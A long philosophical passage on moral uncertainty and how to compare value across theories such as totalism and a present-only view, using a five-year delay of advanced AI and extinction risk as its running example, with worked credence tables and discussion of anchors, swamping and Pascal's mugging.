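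A sceptic can answer that her remark is about rank. Tax evasion used to be near the bottom of her list of wrongs, just above jaywalking, and now it is near the top. This reading gives her remark a meaning without comparing amounts across views. But rank depends on what else is on the list. If she also came to believe that a hundred trivial habits were slightly wrong, tax evasion would move up relative to the whole list without becoming more serious.

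Rankings alone also can't explain why hedging seems sensible. Someone who thinks eating meat is probably harmless but might be gravely wrong seems to have a reason to avoid it. That reason depends on how serious the possible wrong is compared with a small loss of pleasure, and we can't compare the two if we know only where each theory ranks eating meat.

The sceptic can still reject all these judgments as confused, but that is hard to justify. The arbitrary-unit argument assumes that a moral theory is nothing more than its ranking of gambles, and this assumption is no more obvious than the judgments it would overturn. Theories also include claims about why things are good or bad. However, rejecting the sceptic's assumption shows only that some comparisons have a meaning, not that k is 1.

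### Versions of a theory that differ only in how much things matter

If there is more to a theory than its ranking and ratios, two theories could share both and still differ. For example, a woman might believe that a friend's welfare counts ten times as much as a stranger's, because friendship gives it extra value, and later decide that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might conclude that friendship adds nothing, so that everyone counts for 1, or that she stands in a relationship like friendship to all human beings, so that everyone counts for 10.

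Whether she concludes that her friends matter less than she thought or that strangers matter more, she will rank every option and every gamble the same way. Yet the second conclusion is an amplified version of the first, on which everything matters ten times as much. Killing a stranger is wrong for one reason on the first version and for two on the second. It might also be fitting for her to feel disappointed on reaching the first conclusion, but not the second. If she has some credence in a rival theory, the amplified version will outweigh it in more of the cases where they conflict.

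Some philosophers explain this with a universal scale, on which options have amounts of value in the way that objects have amounts of mass. They draw on a debate about whether everything in the universe could have had twice its actual mass. If mass consists only of relations, such as one stone's being heavier than another, doubling every mass would change nothing, because all the relations would stay the same. The doubled universe is a real possibility only if each object has a mass of its own. Similarly, if each option has its own amount of value, there can be a theory on which everything matters twice as much. This view also explains simpler remarks, such as that the world could have been better than it is.

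Critics object that nobody has explained where the universal scale comes from. The account also requires real moral properties, and someone who doubts that these exist may find that some of her theories still can't be compared. (A rival account makes comparisons the result of the uncertain person's own ideal deliberation.)

The universal scale gives premise 2 a clear meaning but makes it less certain. For any positive number k, there is a version of the present-only view on which a present person's welfare matters k times as much as it does on totalism. Equal value is the version where k = 1, which is one of infinitely many. Someone unsure which version is right has to divide her credence among them, and a version with a large k can have a large effect even if she thinks it very unlikely.

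With the five-year delay, present people lose a net 0.32 trillion life-years and future people gain 70 trillion. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in totalism and splits the other 90 per cent between the ordinary present-only view and a version on which present people matter a thousand times more. The sum, in trillions of life-years on the totalist scale, is as follows.

| Credence in the thousandfold version | Credence in the ordinary version | From totalism | From both present-only versions | Expected value of delay |
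|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | +7.0 | −0.3 | +6.7 |
| 1% | 89% | +7.0 | −3.5 | +3.5 |
| 2% | 88% | +7.0 | −6.7 | +0.3 |
| 3% | 87% | +7.0 | −9.9 | −2.9 |

Launching early is better when the credence in the thousandfold version is above about 2.1 per cent. For a version on which present people matter a million times more, a credence of about 1 in 48,000 is enough. Few people can tell whether their credence in such a strange theory is 1 in 40,000 or 1 in 60,000, yet launching early would be better only at the first of these.

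But totalism has amplified versions too. Suppose she moves one thirtieth of her credence in each view to its thousandfold version. The present-only side gets 3 percentage points, as in the last row, and the totalist side gets a third of a percentage point. Both sides of the sum then grow by the same factor, about 34, and delay comes out ahead by about 230 trillion. Whenever she spreads her credence the same way within both views, the factor cancels and the original verdict stands. To reverse it, she needs a reason to think that present people matter much more if future people don't count than if future people do.

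Even an uneven spread of credence must have limits. If her credence in versions of the present-only view halved each time k doubled, every doubling would add the same amount to the average k, so the average would be infinite. Launching early would then beat any finite future, as long as her versions of totalism had a finite average.

She also has to say what she is unsure about. Suppose that, within each view, she gives equal credence to k = 1,000 and k = 1/1,000. If she is sure how much a life-year matters on totalism but unsure how much it matters on the present-only view, the average k is about 500. The present loss becomes 144 trillion, and launching early wins. If she is instead sure how much a life-year matters on the present-only view but unsure about totalism, the future gain grows about 500 times, and delay wins easily. She considers the same two ratios possible in both cases but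 averages different quantities, so her credences about the ratio alone are not enough to calculate expected choiceworthiness. On a universal scale, she can at least ask which view's amounts she is unsure of.

### Where the two hypotheses come from

Most people would give very little credence to the thousandfold version. Doubts about whether future people count are no reason to change one's mind about present people, as with the animals in the two utilitarian theories.

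Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that whether a person is justified in assuming equal units depends on how she arrives at her hypotheses. He imagines someone who can't decide whether to eat fish because he is unsure whether to follow the philosopher W. D. Ross or Peter Singer. Even if Ross and Singer had each written down a function to maximise, this person would have no reason to think the two functions used the same unit. He would still have none if he considered only the functions and forgot the theories they belong to. This matters because Jennifer Carr argued in 2020 that people can maximise expected value by dividing their credence among possible value functions instead of theories. Aboodi accepts that this works once the functions share a unit, but asks how anyone could be justified in believing that they do.

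His second character, Inti, has conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems negligible to her next to human concerns, but she suspects this is a prejudice. Assuming first that the intuition is sound, she gives eating the fish a value of 1, going without it −1, and a morally neutral act 0. She then assumes the intuition is wrong and scores the options in the same unit. She would be just as disappointed to miss lunch if fish matter, so going without still gets −1, but eating gets −6. With equal credence in the two hypotheses, eating scores ½ × 1 + ½ × (−6) = −2.5 and going without scores −1, so she asks for the fish to be taken away.

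Inti's comparison needs no further argument, because she used the same unit to build both hypotheses and her evidence supports giving her lunch the same value in both. Aboodi therefore suggests changing Tarsney's approach so that an agreement between theories matters only as far as the person's evidence supports it.

Someone who asks whether future people count, without changing her view of present people, is in Inti's position and is justified in setting k at 1 or very near it. Someone who has read one philosopher's convincing defence of totalism and another's of a person-affecting view is more like the man choosing between Ross and Singer. Even if both philosophers write about welfare, she would need some reason to think they give a life-year the same importance.

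Any government that tries to weigh its citizens' views has the same difficulty. Those citizens never agreed on a unit, so a minister can't justify setting k at 1 from her own intuitions. She could give each citizen's welfare equal weight, but that is a rule about whom to benefit and doesn't settle how much each moral theory has at stake.

### Whether the two views value the same kind of thing

So far, k has measured how much of one kind of value a life-year has. Tarsney warns that two theories may give the same thing different kinds of value, as well as different amounts. In his example, Clara is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is. She is also unsure whether moral realism is true. She thinks that if it is, certain experiences have value whatever anyone's attitudes are, and pleasure is the only good. If it isn't, she thinks morality can only be the pursuit of whatever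 people happen to value in a distinctively moral way, which includes knowledge and beauty as well as pleasure. Pleasure is good on both theories, but there is no obvious reason why the value it has independently of people's attitudes should equal the value it gets from them.

A similar doubt could affect the choice about AI. Someone might think that totalism is true if welfare has value independently of anyone's attitudes (realism), and that the present-only view is true otherwise, because morality would then consist of claims that existing people make on one another. Equating the value of a life-year on these two views would be no more justified than equating the value of pleasure on Clara's two theories.

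Tarsney adds that doubts about realism do no harm if they are independent of someone's doubts about what is good. They can even be connected to some extent without affecting the verdict on delay. Suppose that someone has a credence of one half in realism, and that her credence in totalism is 19 per cent if realism is true but only 1 per cent if it is false. If both views value a life-year equally whenever the truth about realism is held fixed, the five-year delay is worth

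- −0.32 + 0.19 × 70 ≈ +13 trillion life-years if realism is true
- −0.32 + 0.01 × 70 ≈ +0.4 trillion life-years if it is false.

Both sums are positive, so delay is better regardless of how a life-year's value under realism compares with its value without realism. She would need to make that comparison only if her credence in totalism fell below about 0.5 per cent on one of the two assumptions.

Even people with no doubts about realism may think that totalist and person-affecting value differ in kind. On totalism, an outcome's value depends on how much welfare it contains, so one can work it out without looking at any other outcome. Person-affecting value is often comparative. A patient's death is bad because she is worse off than she would have been, and one can't tell how bad it is without knowing what else could have happened to her. Frick's claim that people's well-being matters because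 people matter suggests that the two also differ in why well-being matters. If a loss to someone is one kind of value and the welfare in the world is another, counting both in life-years doesn't make them equal.

Defenders of the common scale can reply that both views add up welfare, and that the present-only view just leaves some people out. Weighing the two views still requires a comparison between theories, though some defenders deny this, because the views give different answers about the future and someone has to decide how much each answer matters. But the rest of the reply is right about the present-only view as defined here, which assigns an outcome the value P regardless of the alternatives. The reply is weaker for Meacham's view, which defines harm as a shortfall from the best life available. His view gives the same ratios for present people, but it reaches them by comparing outcomes.

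Totalism need not be impersonal. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* distinguishes impersonal versions of utilitarianism from versions concerned with how people are affected. Critics often complain that total utilitarianism treats people as replaceable containers of welfare, but the chapter argues that this is true only of the impersonal versions, which fail to take seriously what is good for a person. A totalist who values welfare because it is good for the people who have it can give the same reason for curing a patient as someone with a person-affecting view. She still has to explain how a future life can be good for a person who would otherwise never exist. That is the dispute about F, and it doesn't affect their agreement on the value of the patient's years.

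If the two kinds of value really are different, a third view that includes both may still connect them, just as a theory that values both pleasure and knowledge can connect one that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge. Suppose that on this mixed view every life-year adds 1 to the value of the world, and a present person's life-year also has a value of w because losing it would be bad for her. An outcome is then worth

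(1 + w) × P + F

Without the personal value, this is totalism, P + F, and without the impersonal value, it is the present-only view, w × P, with k equal to w. The multiplier is therefore how much worse a death is for the person who dies than for the sum of welfare in the world, which someone can at least think about. If she thinks the two are equally bad, k is 1, as premise 2 requires. With a credence of 10 per cent in totalism and the rest in the present-only view, launching early becomes better only if the loss to the person is more than about 24 times as important as the loss to total welfare.

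Any credence in the mixed view itself also supports the delay, because that view counts future people. Even with w at 24, the delay is worth 25 × (−0.32) + 70 = +62 trillion life-years on that view. But the connection fails for someone who believes that personal and impersonal value could not be weighed against each other even if both existed. She has no reason to give k any particular value, and she can't use the 70 trillion life-years on the totalist side to work out how much influence totalism should have on her choice.

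## Other points of agreement that would set a different scale

Premise 3 of the argument for delay is that only the agreement about present people's welfare sets the scale. But totalism and the present-only view also agree on other ratios. If one of those sets the scale instead, launching AI early can be the better choice even for someone who thinks totalism is probably true.

### Several scales for the same two theories

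In 2009, Sepielli proposed treating differences in value as equal wherever two theories' ratios match. Tarsney notes that Sepielli soon abandoned this proposal because the ratios may match within several sets of options, and each set may give a different scale. Tarsney credits this objection to William MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, credits the philosophers Toby Ord and Brian Hedden.

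Sepielli's illustration has five options, A to E, which both theories rank in the same order. These invented numbers fit the pattern he describes:

| Gap in value | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 10 |
| B to C | 1 | 10 |
| C to D | 10 | 1 |
| D to E | 10 | 1 |

The two theories have the same ratios among A, B and C, and again among C, D and E. If we equate the gaps between A and B, we divide the second theory's values by 10, and the gap between C and D is then 10 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second. If we instead equate the gaps between C and D, we multiply the second theory's values by 10, and the gap between A and B is then 1 on the first theory and 100 on the second. The two scales differ by a factor of 100, and the ratios give no reason to prefer either.

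This can easily happen with ordinary moral views. Suppose a woman is unsure whether everyone's welfare counts equally or her family's counts ten times as much as a stranger's. The two views have the same ratios among options that affect only strangers, and among options that affect only her family. She gives each view a credence of one half, and can provide either 10 extra years of life to her brother or 30 to strangers.

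- If strangers are the anchor, helping her brother is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 100 = 55 and helping the strangers is worth 30.
- If her family is the anchor, helping her brother is worth 10 and helping the strangers is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 3 = 16.5.

She should help her brother on one scale and the strangers on the other. As with Simone, the right scale depends on why one group might count for more. If kinship adds to the value that everyone's welfare already has, the strangers' welfare is the better basis for the scale.

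### Extinction as the anchor

Totalism and the present-only view also have more than one set of matching ratios. Consider options that differ only in the chance, q, that humanity dies out immediately. Let P and F be the welfare that present and future people will have if it doesn't. An option is then worth

- (1 − q) × (P + F) on totalism
- (1 − q) × P on the present-only view.

On both views, lowering q from 10 to 8 per cent is exactly twice as good as lowering it from 10 to 9 per cent. Every other ratio between such options matches as well, because P and F shrink together as q rises. By Sepielli's original rule, one could therefore treat extinction as equally bad on both views. The multiplier on the present-only view's values would be

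k = (P + F) / P

In the example of the five-year delay, P is about 11.5 trillion life-years and F is 7,000 trillion, so k is about 610. The delay is still worth about 70 trillion life-years on totalism, but the loss on the present-only view grows from 0.32 trillion to about 195 trillion. With a credence of one half in each view, the expected value of the delay is

½ × 70 − ½ × 195 ≈ −63 trillion life-years

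and launching early wins. The credence in totalism needed to justify the delay rises from about 0.5 per cent to about 74 per cent.

The size of the future has almost no effect on this result. If humanity could expect to last 10 million years instead of one million, the totalist gain would be ten times as large, but k would also rise about tenfold, to 6,100. This is because the extinction anchor counts immediate extinction as an equal loss on both views, much as scaling by range makes the difference between the best and worst options equal on every theory. If that loss is 1, the delay is worth about 0.01 on totalism, because it lowers the risk by one percentage point and the loss from the deaths it causes is tiny compared with the whole future. On the present-only view, the delay is worth 0.010 − 0.038 = −0.028, because 3.8 per cent of present people miss their long lives.

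More generally, let r be the amount by which a delay lowers the risk of extinction, d the share of present people's remaining life-years that it costs, and c the credence in totalism. If the future is very large, delay is better on this scale when

r > (1 − c) × d

For the five-year delay, d is 3.8 per cent. The reduction in risk that would justify the delay depends on the anchor, as follows, in percentage points.

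| Credence in totalism | Anchor: present people's welfare | Anchor: extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.007 | 0.4 |

The extinction anchor can also favour delay. If five more years of research cut the risk from 10 to 6 per cent, delay would be better on either scale at any credence. A one-year pause takes from present people about 0.76 per cent of their remaining life-years, so someone with 10 per cent credence in totalism should accept it if it lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Both reductions are plausible for a dangerous technology. But she would need much better evidence about the risk than on the original scale, where almost any reduction is enough to justify a pause.

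### A scale of any size

Immediate extinction is one of many possible rival anchors. Any set of options in which future people gain m life-years for each one that present people gain can serve as an anchor. In such a set, one more life-year for present people is worth 1 + m on totalism and 1 on the present-only view. Because m is the same throughout the set, both views give the same ratios between gains, and equating the two values gives k = 1 + m.

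| What the options provide | m | k | Credence in totalism that justifies the five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures whose added years mostly replace those of new people | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05% |
| Cures that leave future people unaffected | 0 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Wells that present and future people use equally | 1 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Sea walls that mainly protect later generations | 99 | 100 | 31% |
| A lower chance of immediate extinction | about 610 | about 610 | 74% |

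With suitable options, we can get any positive k. So a defender of premise 3 needs more than matching ratios, because they support both a scale built on sea walls and one built on cures.

### The two-envelope problem

People who compare the moral importance of humans and animals face a similar difficulty, called the two-envelope problem after a puzzle about money. One of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much as the other. You pick one and find £100. The other seems equally likely to hold £200 or £50, which averages £125, so it seems you should swap. But the same reasoning would apply whichever envelope you picked and whatever amount you found. The mistake is to treat the amount in your envelope as fixed while the other varies. If the smaller amount is s, swapping is equally likely to gain or lose s, so before you open either envelope you have no reason to prefer one to the other.

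Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* describes a choice between sparing one human and sparing two elephants from the same pain. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human (a figure the author says is outdated). Suppose also that you give a 50% chance to each individual counting the same and a 50% chance to moral importance being proportional to the number of neurons.

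- With the human's importance fixed at 1, the two elephants together count for 2 or ½, which is 1.25 on average. You should help the elephants.
- With the two elephants' combined importance fixed at 1, the human counts for ½ or 2, which is also 1.25 on average. You should help the human.

If the uncertainty is purely factual, one of these calculations is wrong. Suppose you are sure that only a certain kind of brain activity matters, and you know how much of it a human has but not how much an elephant has. The human's importance is fixed, and the elephants have the higher expected importance. But if you are unsure which moral view is right, measuring brains can't settle which quantity to hold fixed. Reducing Suffering therefore recommends a moral parliament, in which factions representing the views bargain over resources, instead of averaging across them.

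Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, faced the same problem when dividing money between causes. If the unit is an improved human life, an improved chicken life is worth at least 0.01 on a view that includes animals and nothing on a view that counts only humans. A credence of just over 10 per cent in the first view then makes an improved chicken life worth more than a thousandth of an improved human life. Because a dollar can help so many chickens, this would probably direct a great deal of money to them. If the unit is instead an improved chicken life, an improved human life is worth at most 100 on the view that includes animals and an astronomical amount on the view that counts only humans. A credence of just over 10 per cent in the human-only view is then practically enough to give humans priority. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the organisation's post on the problem, found the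 human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it.

Future people resemble the chickens in this example, and present people resemble the humans. Totalism includes both groups, while the present-only view includes only present people. Here, as in the example, the answer can depend on which unit one holds fixed, even if all the facts and credences stay the same.

The analogy is weaker in two ways. Doubts about chickens are partly factual, and people have a reason to use a human unit, because they know from their own experience how bad pain is and can ask how much of the same thing a chicken feels. The dispute about future people is over whether creating them is good. Nobody doubts that they will feel pain and pleasure as we do, and no discovery about their minds would settle the dispute.

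The other difference is that the present-only view gives future people's welfare no value, so that welfare can't serve as a unit for comparing the view with totalism. It can be a unit only for views that give future people some weight. If a view counts future people's welfare at a thousandth of present people's, using future people's welfare as the anchor makes k 1,000, and the five-year delay requires a credence of about 78 per cent in totalism. If the view counts it at a millionth, k is a million and the required credence is 99.98 per cent. With this anchor, the less weight a view gives future people, the more influence it has on the decision, until at zero weight the scale is undefined. With present people's welfare as the anchor, a view that gives future people a tiny weight has almost the same influence as the present-only view, as one would expect.

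### The case for present people's welfare as the anchor

Defenders of the original anchor can point out that it equates something both views value on the same grounds. When a cure adds ten years to a patient's life and changes nothing else, both views count only those ten years. When the chance of extinction falls, the present-only view counts the expected gain to present people, while totalism also counts the gain to future people, which makes up more than 99.8 per cent of totalism's total. The ratios match only because a change in that chance raises or lowers P and F in the same proportion, which does not make the two gains equal.

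Shared content therefore rules out most of the possible scales in the table. The wells and sea walls add value that counts on totalism but not on the present-only view, and cures that replace new people's lives remove such value. Only options that leave F unchanged add the same thing on both views.

After giving up his original proposal, Sepielli defended the scale that people naturally use when they change their minds. In his example, a university student learns about factory farming and comes to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. She concludes that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to humans might be less bad than she thought. Sepielli says this scale is part of the two theories she actually has in mind.

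The same reasoning supports the original anchor for many people. Someone who has cared only about present people may begin to suspect that future people count too. She would then probably think that extinction might be much worse than she had believed. On the extinction scale, she would instead have to think that extinction is just as bad as she had believed, and that a patient's death might matter only a 610th as much.

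The extinction anchor also makes the comparison of moral views depend on forecasts. If scientists found that humanity could expect to last ten times as long, a patient's death would matter about a tenth as much on totalism, relative to the present-only view, as it did before. But a longer future is a good reason for a totalist to care more about extinction, not to care less about someone who dies today.

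### What this defence assumes

Appealing to shared content relies on Tarsney's assumption that if two theories value a good for the same reason, they give it the same amount of value. Sepielli doubts this. He thinks Ross's idea of looking for shared values improves on Sepielli's own early proposal but has a similar problem, because theories may agree on all the ratios, and on the values that explain them, without agreeing on amounts. Sceptics can add that the assumption presupposes the comparison in dispute. Sepielli gives them a more modest answer, which is that the scale exists because the student already has a particular pair of theories in mind. His account therefore doesn't cover people who have no such scale in mind.

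Even when two theories share content, matching them on one shared value may give a different scale from matching them on another. In another example from Reducing Suffering, Jim has a mostly pleasant life and then dies painfully of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian judges that Jim had ten times as much happiness as suffering. A negative utilitarian, who gives more weight to suffering, judges that his suffering counted for ten times as much as his happiness. If the traditional view assigns +10 to his happiness and −1 to his suffering, the negative view's values depend on whether happiness or suffering is used as the anchor.

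| Anchor | Traditional view | Negative view | Average, at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +10 − 1 = +9 | +10 − 100 = −90 | −40.5 |
| Suffering | +10 − 1 = +9 | +0.1 − 1 = −0.9 | +4.05 |

Both views give weight to happiness and suffering, so we can't tell from their shared content alone whether Jim's life was good on balance. Totalism and the present-only view avoid this problem because they share only one good, the welfare of present people. Other person-affecting views may share more with totalism, but extra common ground doesn't always create a conflict. For instance, Meacham's view and totalism both count a future life with welfare below zero as bad by the size of the shortfall. Anchoring the two views on such lives therefore gives k = 1, just as anchoring them on present people's welfare does.

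The defence also depends on people being surer how bad a death is than how bad extinction is. Immediate extinction is as bad as the deaths of 8.2 billion people who each have 1,400 years ahead of them on the present-only view, and as bad as about 5 trillion such deaths on totalism. Someone who moves from one view to the other therefore has to change her mind about either how bad extinction is or how bad a single death is.

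For most people a single death is the better fixed point. They have lost friends and relatives, and much of ordinary morality depends on how seriously they take such losses. Nobody has experienced human extinction, and few people can imagine the numbers involved, so misjudging extinction by a factor of 610 is much easier to explain than misjudging every death one has heard of by that much.

But some people may be in the opposite position, convinced of how bad extinction would be and unsure only why. They might think it is bad either because everyone alive would die or because there would be no future generations, and that it is equally bad whichever explanation is right. The extinction anchor fits their beliefs better than the original one. They would have to accept that each present person's death matters far less if the second explanation is right, and many would probably give up their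 conviction about extinction at that point. It is hard to show that anyone who keeps it has made a mistake.

Someone who can't decide between the two anchors faces a two-envelope problem. Suppose she has a 10 per cent credence in totalism and considers only k = 1 and k = 610. If she is sure how much a life-year matters on totalism but unsure how much it matters on the present-only view, launching early is better once her credence in the extinction anchor reaches about 4 per cent. If she is instead sure how much a life-year matters on the present-only view but unsure how much it matters on totalism, the threshold is about 96 per cent. Someone who starts out caring about present people and is only now considering totalism is more likely to be in the second position, where delay is better unless she is nearly certain of the extinction anchor.

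## Whether so one-sided a result discredits the scale

With present people's welfare as the anchor, someone who is 99 per cent sure that future people don't count should still favour the five-year delay, even though about 310 million people will die during it. Some readers will find this so implausible that they conclude the argument contains a mistake. They could blame the scale or premise 5, the rule that an uncertain person should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

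### A verdict that exposes a bad scale

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, uses totalism and the Average View to show how a scale can produce absurd advice. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, which is now x. On totalism, the policy is better by

24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion × x

and on the Average View it is worse by x/2. The first difference is 12 billion times the second. Someone who takes these numbers at face value should therefore adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the Average View. Hedden thinks this "seems crazy".

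Multiplying the Average View's values by some large number k makes the result less extreme, but Hedden objects that any choice of k is arbitrary. If someone has equal credence in the two views, a policy that halves average happiness breaks even when the new population is 12 billion + k. That is just over 12 billion people if k is 1, and 112 billion if k is 100 billion. Hedden finds nothing in either view that favours one break-even point over another.

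The first scale gave such a strange answer because it assumes that one person's happiness matters 6 billion times as much on totalism as on the Average View. In a world of 6 billion, making one person happier by one unit adds 1 to the total but only a six-billionth to the average, and the scale takes both numbers at face value. If the scale is instead set so that her extra happiness counts equally on both views, k is 6 billion, and the policy is better unless credence in the Average View is above two thirds. That result is no longer absurd, but this k works only for a world of 6 billion, because the same method gives a k of 1 in a world of one person and 2 in a world of two.

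Here the implausible verdict was a good clue that the scale was faulty. The scale for totalism and the present-only view doesn't have this fault, because it gives a benefit to one present person the same value on both views, whatever the size of the population. Its result is one-sided because there are so many future people.

### Cats, muggers and insurance

Greaves and Ord accept that swamping, where one theory decides the matter despite a low credence, can be a reason to reject the method that produced it. If someone is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, any small remaining credence that it is wonderful should not decide what she does, however wonderful it would be.

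They compare such cases to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about expected value that they adapt from Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and says that in return he will use secret powers to give you any finite amount of good you name. You think he is almost certainly lying. But there is some chance he isn't, so if you name a large enough reward, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Yet few people think you should hand it over.

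Giving up expected value altogether for this reason would be rash. Expected value reasoning also explains why people sensibly insure their homes when the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1 per cent. Greaves and Ord therefore think any change to the method should mainly affect cases that combine extremely low probabilities with extremely high stakes.

One such case, which Greaves and Ord call the Effective Repugnant Conclusion, is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion for people who don't believe totalism. For any population A, however large and happy, there is another population, Z, whose members all have lives barely worth living, and an uncertain person should rank Z above A. Suppose A has 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, everyone in Z has a welfare of 1, and someone has a credence of 1 per cent in totalism and 99 per cent in the Average View. If k is 10 billion,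 she should prefer Z once it contains more than about 99 trillion people. A lower credence in totalism only raises the number of people Z needs.

Strictly, the method implies something slightly weaker. On a critical-level view, a new life adds value only if its welfare is above some fixed level α. Greaves and Ord show that a credence of 40 per cent in totalism and 10 per cent in such a view has the same effect as a credence of 50 per cent in a view whose critical level is α/5, so the lives in Z have to be slightly better than α/5. Greaves and Ord doubt that this will satisfy anyone who finds the original conclusion repugnant. It also makes little difference to the decision about AI. If α is worth 50 good years, a future life of 100 good years counts as 90 good years.

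They argue that real decisions about extinction are more like insurance. Anyone's credence that burning cats is wonderful should be far below 0.0001 per cent, but given the state of the debate, an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 per cent credence in totalism and critical-level views. The advice is also not repugnant, because it overrides rather mild preferences at most, and most people already believe that human extinction would be very bad.

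### Whether delaying AI is like buying insurance

Greaves and Ord reached this conclusion using an example in which each existing person gives up a thousandth of a lifetime's welfare. The AI case resembles that example in one way but differs sharply in another.

| Decision | Credence or probability needed | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Insuring a home | Well under 1% | A premium |
| Choosing Safe over Risky | 1% | 0.1% of each present person's welfare |
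| Five-year delay, future of a million years on Earth | 0.5% | The long lives of 310 million people |
| Hedden's population policy | 1 in 12 billion | Half of average happiness |
| Five-year delay, future among the stars | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁸ | The long lives of 310 million people |
| Pascal's mugging | Anything above zero | A wallet |

If humanity can expect another million years on Earth, justifying the delay takes about as much credence in totalism as justifying the choice of Safe. For someone with a credence of 10 per cent, the chance both that totalism is true and that the delay prevents extinction is 1 in 1,000, and people buy insurance against risks of that size.

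A homeowner who buys insurance pays the premium and receives any payout herself, but patients who die during the delay lose everything they might have gained from AI, mostly for the sake of people who don't exist yet. Someone who opposes the delay because she thinks only present people count does not have a "mild" preference. Greaves and Ord can still say that the credence is respectable, but their second reason for trusting the result doesn't apply here.

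The comparison with insurance also depends on a modest forecast of the future's size. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. If such a civilisation had an expected lifespan of a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 10³⁰ life-years, and a credence in totalism of one in three billion billion would be enough to justify the delay. That case is far closer to the mugging. Defenders of delay don't need so large a future, though, and would be wise not to rely on it if their audience already has more than 1 per cent credence in totalism.

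Someone who finds the verdict on AI repugnant can check whether the scale is the problem by imagining that she is certain of totalism. If she would still refuse to let 310 million people die for a one-point reduction in risk, she objects to totalism itself or to always choosing the best outcome, and changing k won't answer her objection. The verdict is evidence against the scale only for someone who would accept the delay if she were certain of totalism but thinks a credence of, say, 10 per cent is too low to justify it.

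### Whether the rule is at fault

Changing k can't prevent swamping in general. Suppose someone has a credence of one in a million in totalism and expects the enormous future among the stars. She would have to set k at about 3 trillion to make launching early the better choice. But if new evidence then convinced her that humanity could expect only a million years on Earth, the same k would make launching early the better choice unless she was more than 99.99999999 per cent confident in totalism. Changing k would have replaced one absurd result with another, which suggests that the rule is at least partly at fault.

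Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats swamping as the moral version of Pascal's mugging, in which a theory that assigns enormous stakes takes the place of the mugger. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have replied that the problem isn't specific to moral uncertainty, and that whatever solves it for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too.

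Baker doubts this. One popular solution puts an upper limit on how good any outcome can be for a person deciding what to do, which means the mugger can't promise enough to make his offer attractive. But totalism has no such limit, because each additional happy person improves the world by as much as the last. Suppose someone adopts a modified theory on which all future people together can matter at most 20 times as much as everyone now alive. With 10 per cent credence in that theory and the rest in the present-only view, the five-year delay is worth

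0.1 × 2.3 − 0.32 ≈ −0.09 trillion life-years

so launching early is better. If she moves just one of those ten percentage points back to ordinary totalism, the delay is worth about +0.6 trillion. To avoid swamping, she would have to rule out the unlimited theory almost entirely, and Baker argues that someone who is really uncertain can't do that. He also rejects scaling theories by variance, because it prevents swamping by making the rule insensitive to what is at stake. Infinite values cause further trouble. If every option might be infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another, the sum is undefined.

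One could also keep the sum but change what goes into it. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, blames swamping on asking how much value each theory assigns to an option. He would instead ask how much one desires the option, supposing that the theory is true. Someone might find that, supposing totalism is true, she wants the delay only ten times as much as she wants an early launch supposing the present-only view is true. She would then favour delay if her credence in totalism were above about 9 per cent. However, people's desires respond poorly to large numbers. If hers would hardly change if the future were a thousand times longer, they may be a poor guide to what totalism implies.

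Hedden objects instead that the rule can't represent theories that leave people a choice. Many people think that giving a large share of one's money to charity is admirable but not required. They might think the same about a generation that accepts great losses for the sake of its descendants. If delay is assigned a higher value than an early launch, the rule makes delay compulsory, even for someone certain that it is optional. If the values are equal, the theory has no influence, and any other theory that ranks one option above the other determines the result. His example of a $1,000 donation shows why better values are hard to find. One may give the money online or keep it, and one may send it by post or keep it. But if one gives, one should do so online, because the money arrives sooner. No single set of values fits all three judgments.

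### Scales built from judgments about what to do

If implausible verdicts can count against a scale, we can also use plausible verdicts to help construct one. Ross proposes doing this by working backwards from judgments about which choice is rational.

For AI, one could start with a much smaller trade. Take someone with 10 per cent credence in totalism and the rest in the present-only view, and ask how many life-years for new people would justify giving up one life-year of a present person. With k at 1, the answer is 10. If she says 100, then

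0.1 × (100 − 1) = 0.9 × k × 1

and k is 11. The five-year delay is still better on that scale, by about 3.8 trillion life-years. Launching early wins only if she would demand more than about 220 life-years for new people. Anyone with this credence who rejects the delay because of its effect on present people therefore has to reject the small trade at 200 to 1 as well, and the small trade is easier to think about than 310 million deaths.

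Hedden objects that Ross's proposal is circular if the rule was supposed to tell people what to do given only their credences. At best, the rule can extend their judgments about some cases to others. Hedden has few such judgments himself, except perhaps where someone is nearly certain of one theory, and he suspects that most readers are in the same position. A theorem by the philosopher Stefan Riedener does not answer this objection. Riedener proves that if someone's judgments about acting under moral uncertainty satisfy certain axioms, and each theory's ranking does too, then those judgments maximise expected value on some scale. But as Hedden points out, people need to have the judgments before they can find the scale.

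Riedener's constructivism goes further and makes comparisons between theories depend on the people who are uncertain. On this view, there is no independent fact about how much a life-year matters on one theory compared with another. The comparison is whatever a person would reach through ideal deliberation about what to do given their uncertainty. Norms for forming beliefs govern that deliberation, and one that might apply, though philosophers dispute it, is to change one's existing beliefs as little as possible.

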